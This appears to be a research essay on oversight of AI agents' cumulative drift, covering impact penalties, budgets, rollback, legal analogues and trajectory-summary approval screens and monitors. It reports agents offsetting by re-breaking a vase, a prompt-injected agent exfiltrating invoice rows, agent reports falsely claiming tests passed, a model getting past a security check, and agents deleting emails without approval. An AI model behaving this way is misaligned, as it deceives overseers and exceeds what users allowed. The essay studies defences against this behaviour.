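Researchers who train AI agents have argued over the same choice. They wanted agents to finish a task without needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room, and without having to list every kind of damage beforehand. An *impact penalty* charges the agent for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

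r(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − β × d(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, *s*′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state has moved from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The paper compares three baselines.

| Baseline | The state it refers to | When the agent cuts the limit from 18 days to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | 30 days |
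| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted | 30 days, or whatever limit people would have set by now without the agent |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action | 18 days |

The team tested them on a simple learning agent in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent has to reach another square. When the starting state was the baseline, the eaten sushi counted as a loss, and with two of the three kinds of penalty the agent took the dish off the belt to prevent it. The inaction baseline removes that incentive because the person would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing.

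In another world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the inaction baseline. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected its reward, and then put it back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour *offsetting*.

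The stepwise baseline avoided both faults. Once the vase is off the belt, the baseline includes a safe vase, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it. But the baseline also includes every earlier cut to the ticket limit. Suppose each 2-day cut earns the agent 3 points, and the penalty is 1 point for each day of difference from the baseline, applied after each of 14 steps. With the stepwise baseline, the agent loses 2 points once for each cut, so every cut is worth making and the limit falls to 2 days. With the starting-state baseline, the penalty for a cut recurs at every later step. The penalty for a cut at the first step totals 28 points, and the agent gains only by making a single cut at the last step, which leaves the limit at 28 days.

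A stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a belt, the vase breaks a few steps later, and by then the baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore predict two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one from the actual state and one from the baseline, and compare them. This penalizes the agent for the breakage when it puts the vase on the belt.

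An agent penalized against the stepwise baseline still has no reason to clean up after itself. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes it being open, so closing it would count as a further change, even though wind or burglars might get in. Under the inaction baseline, the door would have stayed shut, so the agent has a reason to close it. But the inaction baseline also led the agent to break the vase it had just saved.

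Krakovna preferred the stepwise baseline in 2018 but later came to favour the inaction baseline together with a better task reward, which the agent receives for every moment the vase is intact instead of once for the rescue. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a reward large enough to protect the finished work may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of finishing it. Many tasks have no finished state, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid shutdown. The three regard offsetting as unsolved. Krakovna has also suggested resetting the baseline once a task is complete, though she admits this feels "a bit hacky".

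Unlike a penalty for side effects, a person reviewing a ticket desk can sort changes by purpose. The agent's task was to shorten the queue, so the manager won't want that undone. If the agent also paused a customer survey to save effort, comparing the desk with its starting point will show both changes, and the manager can keep the shorter queue and restart the survey. The agent might still reverse changes temporarily if its reward depends on passing reviews. It might propose a longer time limit just before each review and a shorter one just after, so the manager should look at the whole period and not only at the setting on the day of the review.

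Lindner and colleagues add that inaction isn't always a safe baseline, since an agent that stops steering a car on a motorway will probably crash. At a desk that is losing staff, inaction would leave a long queue that nobody can work through. That queue is the right comparison for a manager who wants to know how much of the change the agent caused. The starting state is better for detecting drift, which depends on the advance verdict.

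Impact penalties remain laboratory tools. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) notes that they depend on observing the state of the whole environment, which it describes as feasible only in simple settings such as grid worlds. A manager who wrote down "30 days" before the first proposal doesn't need to observe the whole environment.

### Budgets that count every step

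An impact penalty discourages change, while a *cumulative budget* sets in advance the total change allowed and subtracts each step's change from it before the step takes effect. With a 12-day budget at the ticket desk, six cuts use up the allowance, and the software blocks the seventh, leaving the limit at 18 days.

*RATION* (2026), an access-control system for agents, separates limits on single actions from limits on totals. For example, a user might allow at most $200 per transfer and at most three emails in the whole task.

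*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how much the difference between checking each order and tracking the total can matter when many agents act at once. In its simulation, fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000. The company tolerated $250,000 of *exposure* in a trading day, meaning money it could not get back by cancelling or reselling. A price alert then prompted all fifty agents to buy. Checks on individual orders approved every purchase, and exposure exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. With a thousand agents, it reached 48 times the limit. When the software charged each order to one shared budget before allowing it, no run exceeded the limit.

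The budget also limited how much attackers could move by splitting a large transfer into small orders. When simulated attackers split a $1.5 million transfer, the checks on single orders let all of it through, while the budget let through $459,000 no matter how small the orders were.

Mohammadi also tried a circuit breaker, which halts every agent once observed losses reach the limit. Exposure ended at 1.03 times the limit with instant information, and at 2.2 times the limit with information 50 time steps late, which was hardly better than having no shared control. A periodic review works like a delayed circuit breaker, which is a good reason to count each step's estimated loss against the limit before the step runs, wherever the software can make that estimate.

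The budget also had drawbacks. It admitted only 14% of the purchases that agents proposed during the price spike, partly because it cautiously counted 52% of each order's value against the limit, when the average loss was 25%. Real exposure can still exceed the budget if a final sale is labeled refundable, or if losses that were priced as independent happen together. The people who proposed the budget also wrote the simulation, so the exact ratios are weak evidence about real companies. The basic result doesn't depend on the simulation, because a limit on each order does not limit the total.

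Most budgets refill, and a refill can bring back the problem of a moving baseline. Mohammadi notes that short budget periods limit sudden bursts while longer ones limit sustained campaigns. If the ticket desk's 12-day budget refilled every quarter, the limit could fall from 30 days to 18 in one quarter and to 6 in the next. *FinHarness* (2026), a safety monitor for financial agents, lets old risk fade instead. It multiplies a session's running risk by 0.7 at each turn, unless any of a certain set of warnings has fired. This is reasonable for sudden attacks, but a total that fades this way can't register slow change. If every two-day cut added 2 to the total, the total would level off just below 6.7 and never reach 12.

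When a team needs more than its budget, Mohammadi's design has an authorised person grant a separate, recorded exception and leaves the budget unchanged. At the ticket desk, the person reviewing the seventh cut would have to decide whether to allow more than 12 days in total, and the 12-day limit would still apply to the agent's next request.

Days on a closing limit are easy to add up, but most agents take many kinds of action. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes tracking several quantities over an agent's session, including the privileges of the tools it uses, the number of data sources it touches, how often it reads sensitive records and what share of its actions need elevated permission. A steady rise in these could reveal a dangerous sequence even when every action is authorised, though someone still has to decide how large a rise is too much.

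### How often to look

The ticket software can check the total change at every approval, because that takes only a subtraction, such as 30 minus 16. Checking the effect on customers takes at least a month, because a sample of tickets must stay on the old limit for 30 days to show the late replies. An agent could easily make all 14 proposals in that month. A review on a fixed date therefore gives weak protection against a fast agent. The manager does better to schedule the review after a certain amount of change and refuse further cuts until the results are in.

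When people do the reviews, the overseer has to balance their time against the harm that builds up between reviews. Suppose a review takes 50 minutes, and each cut does harm equivalent to 4 minutes at every step, from the step that approves it until a review reverses it. With a review every *k* approvals, the average per approval is 50/*k* minutes of reviewing plus 4(*k* + 1)/2 minutes of harm. The total is lowest at *k* = 5, at 10 + 12 = 22 minutes. If each cut did four times as much harm, the best interval would be every three approvals.

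That calculation assumes that a failed review can put everything back.

### Undoing what a review finds

A manager who finds that the limit has fallen to 10 days can refuse the next cut, but that doesn't undo the ten already made. The review can correct the result only if there is a way to reverse those cuts.

According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an earlier state can be restored exactly only if somebody recorded it in full, the person or agent restoring it can already write it back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The ticket limit meets these conditions, since the manager can type "30" into the settings page, but the effects of changing it don't, because customers whose tickets closed have already taken their business elsewhere.

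Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes by how reversible their effects are. Of the 203 tools they judged able to change something, they put 115 (57%) in the most severe class, which includes disclosures that no backup can undo. These are draft labels made with the help of AI. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, he agreed with 75 of 148 labels and rated most of the others as harder to undo.

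Experiments show that an early review is more useful than a late one, because undoing an agent's changes can also destroy work that other people have done since. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy wiped out the colleague's work. Merging the original, the agent's version and the colleague's version kept the colleague's edit when it was in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created could also delete a row somebody had added since. The database then looked exactly as it did at the start, so a review that compared only the current state with the starting state would have missed the loss.

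An agent's own memory makes it harder to restore an earlier state. If the manager restores the 30-day limit but keeps the agent's notes, the agent may continue from where it stopped. If the manager wipes the notes, the agent may begin the same series again with no record that it failed. *AgentRewind* (2026) addresses both problems by restoring an agent's working context together with its environment and keeping information from earlier attempts. This works inside the system but does not undo effects outside it. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a restored agent may send a slightly different version of a request it has already made, and the outside service may treat it as new, so a customer could get two refunds. The recovery systems the paper compares do not remove the need to reconcile effects that have already reached outside services. *Always-On Agents* (2026),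 a survey of agents that run continuously, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers and finds that even fewer can reverse outside effects such as payments.

The manager should decide before the first cut what will happen if the review fails, because by the tenth approval the manager will have ten decisions to defend and so a reason to find the result acceptable. One option is to make every change provisional, so that the limit returns to 30 days unless the manager confirms the new figure at the review. The company can also wait to reduce its support staff until the new limit passes the review, so that it can still afford to go back to 30 days.

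### Laws that add up the steps

Several areas of law have rules for treating a series of small steps as one large one.

The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before approving it, though it doesn't stop them from approving a harmful one. An agency that divided a project into parts could make each part look minor. In 1971 a federal appeals court considered an expressway through parkland in San Antonio. The Secretary of Transportation had approved the sections on either side of the park and left the middle for later. The judges saw that building the two ends would make the middle almost inevitable, and they required the government to consider the road as a whole. Congress later let Texas proceed without federal money, and the state built the expressway.

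In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, wrote the principle into binding rules. Agencies had to study connected projects together and consider the cumulative effect of "individually minor but collectively significant actions", a phrase that also fits the ticket desk. In 2014 a federal appeals court relied on these rules to hold that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had wrongly reviewed four upgrades to one gas pipeline separately, but the company had already finished building them.

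Much of this no longer applies. The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its rules with effect from 11 April 2025, as its chairman explains in a memo to federal agencies, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Scarlett, 2025). *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final. In May 2025 the Supreme Court also decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about a planned railway in Utah that would have encouraged oil drilling and refining elsewhere. According to Scarlett's summary of the ruling, an agency doesn't have to analyse the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, that fall outside its authority, or that somebody else would have to start. One approved step is nearly always separate in time from the next, so a rule with this exception would give little protection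 against drift.

Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025) reports that in September 2025 a federal appeals court held that, after *Seven County*, FERC did not have to study a pipeline together with the power plant whose new gas turbine it was meant to supply. The Interior Department dropped its requirement for cumulative analysis in February 2026, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026). In June 2026, FERC decided that a separate study of cumulative effects goes beyond what the law requires and works against the aim of informing decisions, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *FERC Determined NEPA Does Not Require a Cumulative Impacts Analysis* (2026). FERC had to carry out those studies itself, so it isn't a neutral judge of their value.

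The statute still requires agencies to study the reasonably foreseeable effects of the project in front of them, including irreversible commitments of federal resources, and they may look more widely if they think it useful. *Kleppe v. Sierra Club*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision that *Seven County* did not overrule, required an agency to consider related proposals together if they were pending before it at the same time. That rule would not cover the ticket agent's proposals, which arrive one after another.

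Applicants notice such gaps. American Legal Blogger (2025) advises that companies can improve their chances of a narrower review by submitting only some portions of a project to FERC when the rest may fall outside its jurisdiction. Although this is ordinary legal advice, it also describes salami tactics.

Under the *step transaction doctrine* in American tax law, a court can treat formally separate steps as one transaction and tax the result. Judges have used three tests, which ask whether the parties had bound themselves at the outset to take the later steps, whether they intended the end result all along, or whether the early steps would have been pointless without the later ones. In *Heyen v. United States* (1991), a woman had given blocks of shares to 29 people, keeping each gift small enough to be free of gift tax. Most of the recipients soon passed the shares on to her family, and the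 court taxed her as if she had given them to the family directly.

These tests check whether the steps were planned together or depend on each other. They would work for an agent that deliberately splits a request, if someone could prove the intent. But an agent that proposes two days fewer each time the queue grows has no plan, and each cut is useful by itself, so the doctrine would treat the 14 cuts as separate.

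Merger law relies more on adding up purchases, which needs no evidence of intent. Under the European Union's merger regulation, two or more deals between the same parties within two years count as a single deal. In the United States, a company buying more shares in the same target must include the shares it already holds when working out whether to notify the authorities. A firm that buys many small rivals from different owners can fall outside both rules. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission sued one such buyer, U.S. Anesthesia Partners, over more than a dozen purchases of anaesthesia practices in Texas. Under that year's US merger guidelines, the authorities may examine a whole series of acquisitions.

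Mergers also provide some of the best evidence on whether the reach of a review changes behaviour. The economist Thomas Wollmann's 2019 study *Stealth Consolidation* examined a 2001 change in US law that exempted many smaller deals from advance notification. Mergers between competitors then rose sharply among the newly exempt deals, so companies evidently respond to what reviewers can't see. It is harder to say whether a rule that added up each buyer's deals would have stopped these mergers, since the authorities would still have had to challenge the series and win.

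### Retesting AI models after many small updates

AI developers face a version of this problem with their own models, which can change a great deal through updates that each seem too small to justify a full round of safety tests. Three companies set thresholds for retesting. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework called for new evaluations whenever *effective compute*, a measure of training that combines computing power with better methods, more than doubled. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Anthropic's 2023 policy set its thresholds at a fourfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning.

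Anthropic's October 2024 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy compared each model with the last one that had gone through a full assessment. It called for another full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. If every release raises effective compute by half, four releases raise it about fivefold (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), so the fourth triggers a full assessment. A developer who compared each release only with the one before would see a 50% increase every time and never reach the fourfold threshold.

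This baseline also moves, since it resets after each full assessment. That does less harm here than at the ticket desk, because the baseline is used only to decide when to test. The assessment itself compares the model with fixed thresholds, such as whether it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon.

Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six, explaining that more time would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. It also disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. All three companies have since rewritten their policies, so these figures show how the idea entered the industry, not the rules in force in late 2026.

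An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model shows what testing changes separately can miss. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback and the model's memory of users. OpenAI later wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the model into flattering its users. The update had done well in the company's standard evaluations and user trials. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Within days the company began restoring the previous version, which it had kept, but it could not take back what the model had already told people.

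## Approving each action with a summary of the whole trajectory

A cumulative review catches drift only when someone conducts one. The other remedy is to include a *trajectory summary*, a condensed account of the earlier steps and their combined effect, in every approval request. The overseer then bases each decision on the proposed action, the original instruction and the combined effect of the earlier steps, rather than on the proposed action alone, as in ordinary step approval.

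At the ticket desk, the manager would usually see the request "Set the closing limit to 16 days?" With a summary, the manager might read: "You asked the agent to keep the queue short. The limit was 30 days when the agent started and is now 18. This change would make it 16. Under the old limit, about 50 of every 1,000 silent customers replied after day 16."

The summary lets the manager see how this cut adds to the earlier ones without having to remember or look up the original limit. But a manager who has got used to 18 days may still judge the proposal against 18 rather than the original limit, so the summary's value depends on whether people use it to judge the whole change.

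### The invoice and the ledger

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen that includes a summary of the whole trajectory, called the *Cumulative Consent Ledger*. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Partway through, hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

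The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The request is a violation only because of the file's history, so a reviewer has to connect it with an earlier step to see the problem. By contrast, a reviewer can spot a payment to a prohibited recipient from the request alone.

The ledger screen quotes the user's restriction word for word. It lists the exact tool, file and recipient beside the file's recorded history. These details come from a record of what the software did, not from the agent's description. A short statement directly above the buttons gives the combined effect: the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and approval would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind this statement, and the screen marks any missing evidence. The screen doesn't label the request a violation,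 so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

To test the design, the team recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of four groups a different screen. Every participant judged 12 requests about email, shared documents or purchasing, for 960 decisions in total. Half the requests violated the user's instructions.

| Screen | What the reviewer saw | Violating requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
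|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | The original instruction and every earlier event as well, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | The same facts as the full log, organised around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

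About three-quarters of the fall in bad approvals came from giving reviewers more information, before anyone organised it. The ledger itself accounts for the gap between the last two rows, which is ten decisions out of 120. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues put that gap at 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer bad approvals to 3.8 points more. The ledger may therefore be much better than a log or no better at all. The evidence that a ledger beats a plain prompt is firmer, since that gap is almost 31 points.

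The result was weakest in the cases that most resemble drift, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers with the log and reviewers with the ledger each approved 7 of 30 bad requests of this kind. Workflow length doesn't seem to explain this, because in 12-step workflows the ledger group approved 13 of 60 bad requests and the log group 20 of 60. These subgroups are small and overlap. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement is too compressed to convey an effect that passes through several files, and they suggest showing the derivation step by step.

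Approvals of legitimate requests also fell slightly with each addition to the screen. The ledger group approved 103 of 120 legitimate requests, compared with 110 in the plain-prompt group, and the study is too small to rule out a larger loss. The tradeoff depends on how rare bad requests are. If the same rates held at a company where one request in 100 is bad, the ledger would prevent about 31 bad approvals in every 10,000 requests and cause nearly 580 more refusals of good requests, compared with a plain prompt. That tradeoff might be acceptable for sending files outside the company, where a mistaken refusal causes a short delay, but not for routine edits.

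The same rates probably wouldn't hold, because people who rarely see a bad request tend to stop looking for one. The participants were also unpaid volunteers from social media who worked through fixed scenarios in about 20 minutes, and the analysis didn't follow a plan registered in advance.

The more important limit for drift is that every violating request in the scenarios broke a restriction the user had stated, so the reviewer had something to compare it with. The ticket manager stated no restriction. Quoting "keep the queue short" above a proposal for a 16-day limit makes the cut look like what the manager asked for, and a reviewer checking the request against the manager's instructions would find nothing wrong. The ledger's method helps at the ticket desk only if the manager wrote down a limit beforehand or the software supplies the starting value.

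### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

Other experiments give less reason to expect that a better summary leads to better judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three Microsoft Research studies, in each of which 12 employees of a large technology firm checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. They mostly judged finished results, which is closer to reviewing the combined outcome of many steps than to approving a single step.

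The first study used the agent's existing display, which lists every step and adds summaries along the way. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

Some participants also changed what they wanted once they saw what the agent had produced. One asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found five of the six, and called that "probably good enough". A summary that compares the outcome with the original request doesn't stop a person from then relaxing the request, as the developers in Shankar and colleagues' study relaxed their criteria.

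The second study compared three kinds of summary, which the researchers made by hand. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

Participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart, which showed the process most prominently, did worst. A summary that lists 14 modest cuts, each with a sensible reason, would also describe a reasonable process, so the manager needs to see the two-day limit that results from them.

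In the third study, the team built the checklist into the agent's step-by-step record and compared this version with the ordinary display. Each participant judged four answers with each version, two of which were wrong. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new version and 271 with the old one, although with so few people the difference could be chance. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new version and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

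The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The improvement of two judgements came from two correct answers that people rejected with the old display and nobody rejected with the new one. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the old one (3.6).

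The checklist's content may help to explain this, because the researchers wrote it from the agent's own account. It made that account clearer but repeated its mistakes, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. Participants could also open a browser and do the task themselves, which may have reduced any difference between the two versions.

In the ledger study, by contrast, confidence matched accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. Hossain and colleagues wrote the ledger's statements to be correct in every scenario. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that the accuracy of the summary caused the different results. Hossain and colleagues propose a study that could test this by giving reviewers deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries. They acknowledge that a confident but mistaken summary could produce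 the over-reliance their design is meant to prevent.

### Who writes the summary

The easiest source of a summary is the agent itself, which already ends most tasks with a message about what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with the software's log of the agent's actions, using a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on real projects.

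On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. When the researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of actions the agent had taken, it recovered about a fifth of the log. Some omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. Reports were about equally thin whether or not a developer later had to correct the agent's code, so a thin report doesn't indicate a problem with the code.

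The omissions matter more when a report includes a result that nothing in the log supports. According to one report, all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched the test files and never run them during that session. According to another, the agent had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such step.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how common such claims are, because the language model they used to judge whether the log supported each claim proved unreliable. Of the 99 claims they also judged by hand, the model accepted 66 and the human coder accepted 36. They reported the failure and drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. The result is still a reason for caution about having a second model write the summary, since the model in this test accepted many claims that the human coder rejected.

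They also found that the further the agent had departed from its original plan, the more closely its reports resembled that plan. At the ticket desk, a report might describe "a modest adjustment to the closing limit", as planned on the first day, when the limit is already down to 10. Part of this pattern follows from how they measured it. If every planned step occurs in the log in the planned order, then whatever a report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so it cannot score as closer to the plan. In sessions where the agent abandoned its plan, the measure doesn't force reports to score as closer to the plan, but they did lean towards it. The evidence therefore supports the milder claim that a report can describe the intended work after the actual work has changed. It comes only from coding agents, most of them Claude Code, and only from sessions in which the agent stated a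 plan.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, distinguish two dangers here. *Compression* is when a short summary hides the step that mattered, and *substitution* is when the system that acted also writes the explanation and performs the check that justify the action. They examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. Of these, 37 clearly described a record of the agent's actions, but only 4 clearly described a checker independent of the agent. One person did nearly all the classification. Companies may also have checks they don't publish, so the counts show how little an outsider can verify, not how many systems lack a check.

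The ledger avoids substitution by drawing its facts from a separate event record, in which software outside the agent's control logs each action's actual details and effects. When the agent writes a file, the monitor treats the file as if it may contain anything the agent read to produce it, so a sensitive origin can't drop out of the history unnoticed. Before a consequential action, the monitor works out the combined effect and compares it with the user's instructions. It then classifies the action as allowed, as a violation, or as undetermined because there isn't enough evidence.

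In a test on 120 scripted violations, the monitor flagged 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It caught 38 of the 40 that were visible in the request itself and 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps. When Hossain and colleagues removed its memory of earlier steps, it caught only 16 of those 80, which is good evidence that it needs the history to catch most violations of this kind.

The team also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. With one test agent, runs that ended in a forbidden effect fell from 52 of 120 to 6, and with the other from 58 to 7. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. These results were better than those of any approval screen, although the agents were small models and the tasks were artificial. When a rule is explicit, software that applies it seems to protect more than software that helps a person apply it. The ticket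 manager has no explicit rule, so a person still has to decide.

The separate record has to be complete. When the researchers withheld some events, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. It also returned "unknown" more often, and because the software blocked those actions too, only about 77% of legitimate tasks went through. An agent that works across several companies' services will usually leave such gaps in the record. A complete record is easier to keep for the ticket desk, since the settings page already records every change to the limit.

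### OpenAI's trajectory monitor

A system that reads everything the agent does could also write the summary. OpenAI built one such system in 2026 after its long-running model got past a security check in steps that each looked acceptable. The system monitors the trajectory for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety limit. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the work continue.

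A ledger shows the user the combined effect at every approval, but the user has to recognise the problem. OpenAI's monitor alerts the user only when it detects a possible problem, which takes less of the user's attention but relies on the monitor's judgement. OpenAI also gave users better ways to inspect long sessions, but a person who gets no alert has little reason to look.

OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by rerunning the model in a small set of internal working environments where it had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. It also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access.

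This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no number of environments, detection rate or false alarm rate, and mentions no check by anyone outside the company. The replays were also inexact, because the model doesn't always act the same way twice. Since the environments came from known failures, the test gives little information about new kinds of failure. The severity ratings are also debatable. In one miss rated minor, the model issued a command that would have tried to stop every process it could on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

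The ticket agent would probably never trigger such a monitor, because it asks permission every time and doesn't bypass any controls. The question in OpenAI's post about what outcome a sequence of actions is working toward is the right one for drift. To answer it for the ticket agent, a manager would need a forecast, such as "at this rate the limit will reach 2 days in seven more approvals", and would have to judge whether that outcome is acceptable. A monitor could supply the forecast, but it couldn't tell whether the forecast was a problem without a stated limit on what is acceptable.

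### How a summary can hide drift

OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks, and trained the new model to remember them better. Other companies' models have this problem too. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long task the software periodically replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a process developers call *context compaction*. These summaries are written for the agent, but the same sort of model would often write the overseer's summary, and researchers have measured what such models leave out.

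Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, modelled an experiment on the Meta researcher's deleted emails. They asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, and told it not to act until the user approved. In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. It then received a message to continue, which didn't authorise any deletion, but it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait for approval.

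One of these summaries also misstated the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions. Anyone who compared the agent's next deletion with that description would have found it acceptable. A summary can hide drift this way even when it lists every action correctly, because its description of the task has changed along with the actions.

Suppose the ticket manager originally wrote, "Keep the queue short, but don't shut out customers who reply late." After several rounds of summarising, the task might read, "Continue reducing the closing limit." The next two-day cut and every cut after it would fit that goal.

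Summaries seem especially prone to dropping prohibitions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept 81% of what users had asked for. They lost 6% of the requests about what to build, about 36% of the instructions on how to work, and about 37% of those on what to leave alone. The researchers think a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include prohibitions.

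The loss also grows with repeated summarizing. In another experiment, Salle and colleagues gave coding agents a programming task with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the software had asked for summaries that preserved constraints. The agents wrote each summary from the previous one, so a rule omitted once could not reappear.

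The omissions would be hard to notice from the agents' results. For the two models with the largest context windows, task scores hardly changed however often the software summarised. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of about 0.5 of the three rules per summary, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. Newer models may do better. The lost rules didn't cause the cheating the researchers saw, because it had begun before the first summary.

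Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses, with summaries keeping only 17% of users' constraints on average in their main tests. But they inserted most of those constraints into long conversations about other things and mostly used smaller models, so the 81% from real sessions is probably a better guide to ordinary use. Even at 81%, a single summary loses about one instruction in five.

Their remedy was to keep the user's constraints in a separate list instead of relying on the summary. A small language model extracts the constraints from the user's messages alone, and the software attaches the list to every summary. The list retained over 90% of constraints in all three test settings, and the agent then chose the action that complied in 93% to 96% of test questions. Agents can still violate a constraint they have been reminded of. In the inbox experiment, 13 sessions had unapproved deletions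 even when the condition was repeated in the first message after compaction, down from 30 without the reminder.

The designs protect against different failures.

| Design | If the summary leaves out the decisive step | If the summary restates the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | No protection | No protection |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | Links each item to the agent's record, and lists choices the agent made without asking | States the requirements separately, but the ticks follow the agent's account |
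| Cumulative Consent Ledger | States the combined effect and links it to recorded events | Quotes the original instruction word for word |
| Separate list of constraints | No protection, since the list covers only instructions | Keeps the user's constraints outside the summary |
| OpenAI's trajectory monitor | Reads the whole trajectory | Looks for breaches of the user's constraints, so it depends on having them right |

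These designs leave open how the summary should word the total. "You have already approved six similar cuts" and "the limit has fallen from 30 days to 18" can describe the same history. The first reminds the manager of decisions they may want to defend, which might make a seventh approval easier, while the second shows them the original limit. The second better fits the ledger's practice of stating effects without verdicts, but none of these studies compared such wordings.

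Quoting only the original instruction can also mislead, because people change their minds for good reasons. In the Microsoft studies, some participants added to their orders after seeing a menu, and others asked for a different format after seeing the first result. Software that held them to their first sentence would not have given them what they wanted. But quoting only the latest instruction can hide a drift in the manager's standards, because the manager will have rewritten the instruction to match. The software could show both versions with their dates, so that a manager approving a 16-day limit can see that they loosened the rule last month.
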